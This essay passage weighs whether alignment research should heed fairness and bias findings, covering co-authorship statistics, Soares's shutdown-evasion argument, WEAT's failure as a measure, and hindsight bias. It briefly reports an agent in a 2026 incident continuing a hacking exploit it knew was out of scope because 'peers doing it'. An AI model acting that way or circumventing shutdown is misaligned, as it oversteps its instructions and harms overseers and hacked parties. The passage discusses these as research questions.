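Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between the fields by studying co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, the broader field that includes fairness research. Only 609 of these (9.5%) matched keywords from both lists.

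Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If the 1,233 authors who wrote only on safety and the 1,003 who wrote only on ethics had chosen collaborators without regard to camp, the figure would have been about half. But another 2,328 authors, or 51%, had a mixed record. The percentages for the two camps (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) combine to exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to one camp or the other. The calculation therefore seems to have either assigned each mixed author to a camp or left them out, which would exaggerate the divide.

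According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The best-connected 5% of authors similarly lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains linking a safety author to an ethics author. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific people connect much of the network however its members are labelled, so the 88.1% figure is poor evidence of a divide. A better sign is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs are linked within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

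Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't measure who reads whose work. Their data also exclude journals and preprints, and much alignment research appears only as preprints or forum posts. Reference lists are more direct evidence of readership, and they are mixed. For example, Gao and colleagues cited none of the work on detoxification, while Christian and colleagues cited both Dixon and Sap.

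Discounting findings about bias and toxicity means deciding that they deserve little weight as evidence about more capable systems. This goes further than studying bias and toxicity separately from alignment, which does no harm by itself.

### Reasons to discount

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Paul Christiano (2022), a coauthor of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave one of the best-known arguments for keeping the subjects apart. He treats alignment as a purely technical problem, separate from decisions about how a product should behave. If one company wants a chatbot that never swears and another wants one that swears freely, a good alignment technique would serve both, and alignment researchers needn't take a side.

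Christiano put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. He feared that companies would use alignment techniques to make extremely cautious, inoffensive products, and that annoyed customers would turn against alignment as a whole. A reader of his post gave the example of Stability AI, which had retrained its image generator on pictures filtered to remove sexual content. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, presumably because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of them, and some users began to think they would have to train their own models.

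This worry about publicity is reasonable, but it doesn't make findings about bias poor evidence. Christiano's own examples of misaligned behavior include chatbots that say offensive things against their developer's wishes, and he welcomes such systems as a place to test alignment methods. The image generator is even a reason to read the fairness literature, since the detoxification experiments had shown a year earlier that filtering out abuse can also make a model worse at handling harmless text about some groups.

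Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, offers a more fundamental reason for doubt. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behavior will. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that learns them becomes capable in fields it never trained on.
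2. Those lessons work equally well for any goal. Nothing comparable pulls the system's goal toward the one its designers had in mind.
3. Restrictions such as accepting shutdown get in the way of most goals. A system that reasons well enough will notice this and look for ways around them.

Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games to let certain characters remove them, and also trains them to answer moral questions correctly. The systems do well, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then their abilities leap forward and the restrictions fail. Soares expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the leap, giving people a false sense of security.

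If this is right, a good bias score on a current chatbot is almost no evidence about a much more capable successor. A bad score could still be informative. Suppose half of all training methods would keep a very capable system under control. Of those, 95% pass a fairness test today, and so do 90% of the methods that would eventually lose control. Passing the test then raises the chance that a method would keep control from 50% to only 51%, while failing it lowers the chance to 33%. Soares's argument is about successes that don't carry over to more capable systems, so it gives much less reason to ignore failures.

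The example depends on early and late failures having something in common, and sometimes they don't. A weak system may fail for reasons that don't affect a strong one. The image model that labeled too many cooks as women, for instance, probably did so because it often had to guess.

Soares concedes that skeptics of the theory are likely to stay skeptical until it is too late, since most of the advance evidence is already available. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as might systems that pass certain levels of ability without the predicted collapse. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposing argument that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise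 them, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

Political pressure may also distort the evidence on bias. A reader of AI safety researcher Stephen Casper's reply to Christiano complained of social pressure to take "intellectually weak concerns" about bias seriously. If people with doubts keep quiet, outsiders will see too little criticism and overrate the findings. The same reader advised alignment researchers to keep their distance from bias research to win the trust of the engineers who build AI. Another reader answered that research labs tend to see such maneuvers as vaguely dishonest, and that people should simply agree with good work and disagree with bad.

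Some published claims about bias have gone further than their evidence. ProPublica presented its main figures in a table that was easy to misunderstand, and Hofmann and colleagues claimed that human feedback strengthens covert prejudice when their comparison showed no clear change. But ProPublica's critics made their case in public, largely from the same data. Several teams have also reported that language models favor Black and female job candidates. Researchers trying to please critics of discrimination against those groups would be unlikely to publish that result. The pressure seems to affect headlines more than measurements, and readers can guard against it by checking the numbers.

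A simpler argument for keeping the fields apart is that it helps researchers focus. In the same discussion, someone pointed out that questions such as how to detect deception would be hard to study in a field devoted to current products. This benefit may be large. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described systems that learn the wrong goal, before anyone had run the CoinRun experiment, and CoinRun isolates the cause better than most studies of deployed software do. Another participant considered near-term harms a lower priority by effective altruists' usual tests of how important, solvable and neglected a problem is. That is a reason not to spend a career on bias, but it doesn't justify ignoring a paper that takes an afternoon to read.

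### Reasons to pay attention

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Deborah Raji, who worked on the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, and Roel Dobbe matched three of the five problems on the alignment field's own list, from the 2016 paper, with real cases.

Two of the cases concern safe exploration, the problem of preventing harm while a system is still learning. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber managers had a way to review how drivers behaved but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Two years earlier, a Tesla had crashed into a truck because its software couldn't tell the truck's white side from the sky. Alignment researchers who study interruptible agents want to guarantee that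 a human can override a system. The Tesla driver could, but he had come to rely on the software and didn't intervene.

Raji and Dobbe use the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations, as their example of harmful side effects. The contest exposed private viewing records, and subscribers sued. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise if the law had not protected such records.

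In the last case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson was trained on a proxy, official guidelines and journal articles. When a highly effective new drug appeared, regulators approved it on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. No doctor trusted the program enough to use it on patients before it closed.

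Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should test their categories against case studies instead of relying on theory. They picked their four cases to fit three categories, so the cases can't show how often practice departs from theory, and none of them is about discrimination. But the two crashes show that a safeguard can exist and work as designed without protecting anyone. That lesson still applies. Großmann cites audits from 2026 that found gaps in the coverage of the systems developers use to monitor their AI.

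Jacob Steinhardt, who has worked on both AI safety and shortcut features, disagrees that current systems are too weak to learn from. He accepts that new abilities can appear suddenly and break a trend, but argues that particular findings often survive such changes. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a neural network give a wrong answer. Networks have changed enormously since then, but Steinhardt knew of none without this weakness. In a similar case from biology, a group of biologists in the last century chose to study viruses that attack bacteria, although some colleagues thought such simple things could teach them little about complex organisms. The group's work led to the discovery of the enzymes on which genetic engineering depends.

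One reader objected that those biologists already knew a lot about humans and could tell which findings were likely to apply. Aliens who had only seen bacteria might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two. Steinhardt also chose his examples after they had succeeded. Still, he usefully suggests asking what produces a finding and what might stop it from holding. A wrong training target remains wrong however capable the system becomes, so the lesson of the hospital audit should carry over. But errors that come from having too few photographs of darker-skinned women should shrink as the data improve.

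Steinhardt also expects a competent network in an unfamiliar situation to follow one of a fairly small set of plausible rules. If so, each documented case of a network learning the wrong rule helps to identify that set, whether the case concerns gender or snow. But Steinhardt accepts that measurements would be unreliable on a very capable AI that deliberately disguised its internal workings, and thinks the main task is to avoid training one.

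Casper adds some practical reasons. Developers of a good recommendation system, for instance, have to separate what people want from what they merely click on, and the same skill would help with more powerful systems. Laws against discriminatory software could also establish auditing methods that later apply to dangerous software. Casper blames public hostility toward alignment far more on the field's neglect of near-term problems than on inoffensive chatbots, and mentions several conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. A deep learning researcher who commented on the post had the same impression. These conversations suggest that the attitude has put some people off, but they are too few to show which cause is larger.

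### What the field may have lost

Alignment researchers lost less time than the gaps between publication dates suggest. Dixon and colleagues explained in 2017 why a toxicity classifier penalized the word "gay", and Christian and colleagues found similar low scores in reward models in 2025. But there were few chatbot reward models to inspect before OpenAI described InstructGPT in 2022, so the delay was perhaps three years. For wrong targets there was no delay, because alignment researchers had described the problem before the hospital audit. The longest gap concerns faults that disappear from a test but remain in the system, which Gonen and Goldberg demonstrated in word vectors in 2019 and Anthropic in a chatbot in 2025. That delay was at most six years, since someone who read the word-vector paper when it came out would have had no modern chatbot to try the idea on.

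Alignment researchers probably lost more by neglecting failures found in real use. People who design their own examples tend to build in failures they already expect. The hospital software is a more demanding example for anyone designing a safety test because it looked accurate.

Alignment research now loses less by discounting bias and toxicity findings, because it has incidents of its own to study. Großmann cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This is more direct evidence of a system knowingly overstepping its instructions than any fairness audit offers.

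Faults that survived attempts to fix them may be the most valuable evidence that alignment research has passed over. Alignment researchers want to know whether a training method removes a fault or only hides it, and they usually test this by planting a fault first. A planted fault may be shallower than a natural one and easier to remove. Nobody planted the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, or the bias in the hiring test, which persisted despite explicit instructions not to discriminate. There are only a few such cases, and it is unclear how hard developers tried to remove each fault. But a researcher can try a new method on a natural fault by running only a few thousand tweets or résumés through a model.

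Reporting results by subgroup takes even less effort. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of requests of one kind and never otherwise, and that kind makes up 1% of its traffic. The overall rate of misbehavior is 0.2%. A test on 500 random requests would miss the problem entirely more than a third of the time, while a test on 50 requests of the right kind would find about ten cases. Fairness researchers routinely break down results by group, which is how they discovered that detoxification harmed the handling of minority dialects even as average toxicity fell. Dubiński and colleagues similarly separated questions with a coding format from questions without one. Subgroup reporting helps only if someone has thought of the right subgroup, but it takes so little effort that neglecting it is hard to defend.

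The value of experience with audits and measurement is harder to estimate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them never define "values" and use people's preferences as a substitute. Smart and colleagues decided to check for definitions only after a first reading turned up so few. They chose and scored the papers themselves and are openly critical of the field, but it is fairly easy to see whether a paper defines its central term.

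In 2019, Jacobs and Wallach warned fairness researchers against measuring unobservable qualities carelessly. Many of those researchers had already adopted a measure with this problem.

### Fairness measures that failed

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, measures stereotypes in word vectors. For a word w and two lists of words A and B, such as words about careers and words about family, it computes

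s(w, A, B) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose "brother" averages 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, for a score of 0.10, while "sister" averages 0.20 and 0.35, for a score of −0.15. The difference of 0.25 means the vectors link men with careers more than they link women with careers. The full test does this for whole lists of male and female words, then divides by the standard deviation.

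The inventors of WEAT wanted to show that word vectors contain associations like those psychologists find in people. Others began using it to judge whether software built on the vectors would be biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers since the start of that year that used WEAT or a version of it for sentences. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether the score predicts what software does, so they ran one:

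1. They trained word vectors on Wikipedia or on tweets, using two common algorithms called word2vec and fastText.
2. They made versions with less bias and versions with more, either by removing up to 5% of the training data or by moving the finished vectors closer together or farther apart.
3. They scored every version with WEAT.
4. They built software on each version. One program worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.
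5. They measured how much the software's performance differed between groups, and checked whether the difference rose and fell with the WEAT score.

Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores tracked bias in the software in only a few conditions. The link was strongest for the pronoun program, which makes sense because both it and WEAT dealt with men, women and careers. Even there, the link was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. English hate speech showed no overall relationship, and gender bias in Spanish showed no positive correlation under any condition. The choice of algorithm could even reverse a bias. With unmodified vectors trained on English tweets, fastText made the software 10 percentage points more precise on hate speech against men than against women, while word2vec made it 4 points less precise. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that some debiasing methods barely rearrange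 the vectors, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose methods that rearrange them more, so superficial debiasing doesn't explain the result.

A mismatch between the two measures explains part of it. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that in most of these comparisons the measures covered different biases. When they used the characteristic words from each software test in the word-vector measure too, correlations were moderate to high for some tests but close to zero for others.

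Newer language models have the same problem. Many bias tests insert a word such as "woman" into a bland sentence and measure the vector that the model produces. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that the score depends heavily on which sentence the researcher chooses. Results from "There is the …" and "The … is there" had a slightly negative correlation, although the two use the same words. Delobelle and colleagues also trained five models to guess people's occupations from their biographies. Some bias measures tracked the gap between men and women fairly closely, but others did not. With only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to rule out chance by the usual standard, so even the good results are uncertain.

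Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, found no correlation between association bias and fairness across the most widely used language models, and argue that there was no reason to expect one. A model might link nursing with women yet sort nurses' applications equally well for both sexes, because each application states the person's job. Another model might not make that link but still make more mistakes about women because it was trained on fewer of their applications.

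These failures are one reason to discount the findings. An alignment researcher who had adopted WEAT as a warning sign in 2018 would have learned little from it and might have felt safer than was justified. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiments led them to warn of a "false sense of security", the same phrase Soares later used in arguing for a similar worry about alignment scores.

The failures can also help alignment researchers, who increasingly look for warning signs in a model's internal activity and need to check whether those signs match what the model does in use. OpenAI's team did part of this check for the toxic persona when they steered GPT-4o with it and saw the model's answers change.

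### Hindsight

Anyone who looks back for fairness findings that resemble later alignment results will find some, even if the findings were useless as predictions. Suppose fairness researchers produced 200 distinct findings and alignment researchers later produced 50 general results. If one in a thousand of the 10,000 possible pairs looks alike by coincidence, there will be ten striking precedents. That is enough for a persuasive article, which would leave out findings without a match, such as WEAT.

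Requiring a shared cause removes many of these coincidences. If one in ten meets that requirement by luck, only one of the ten precedents is left. But the requirement works only if the cause is specific. "The system learned something other than what people wanted" describes almost any machine learning failure, so accepting it as a shared cause would keep all ten.

A fair assessment of this work would also include its failures. Fairness researchers did not warn that training on insecure code could make a chatbot malicious. About a third of all papers on bias in language software dealt with word vectors, according to a survey that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite, and the most common measure of bias in those vectors turned out to be an unreliable guide to the software's behavior.

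It is easy to make a similar mistake with the word "misalignment". Großmann points out that people can call almost any harmful result unintended afterwards, unless someone fixed the intention in advance. Negligence law addresses this by judging an action on what people could have known at the time. The hospital audit does well by this standard, because the program's purpose of helping patients with complicated needs was clear before anyone compared Black and White patients. Twitter's ranking is a weaker case, because a company that wanted people to spend more time on its platform got what it wanted, even if the tweets were angry.

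Hindsight affects the count of precedents more than it affects individual experiments. Karvonen and Marks found that changing the name on a résumé changed the decision, and that result didn't depend on who later took an interest in it.

Even if fairness research did provide early warnings, that wouldn't show it was the best place to look for them. The husky classifier came from research on explaining a model's decisions, and adversarial examples came from research on image recognition. Langosco and colleagues cited work on spurious correlations but none of the main fairness studies. If they could learn the same lesson from either literature, they lost little by reading only one. Fairness research therefore made a smaller unique contribution than the number of precedents suggests. That contribution is probably mostly its examples of faults that arose naturally and persisted after attempts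 to correct them, and its evidence about whom errors harm.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by taking every fairness finding from a single year and asking experts to predict which ones will recur in newer models, on tasks that involve no social group. They could use findings about image recognition or software security from the same year as a comparison. Such surveys are practical, since researchers used a preregistered one to show that experts had not expected emergent misalignment.
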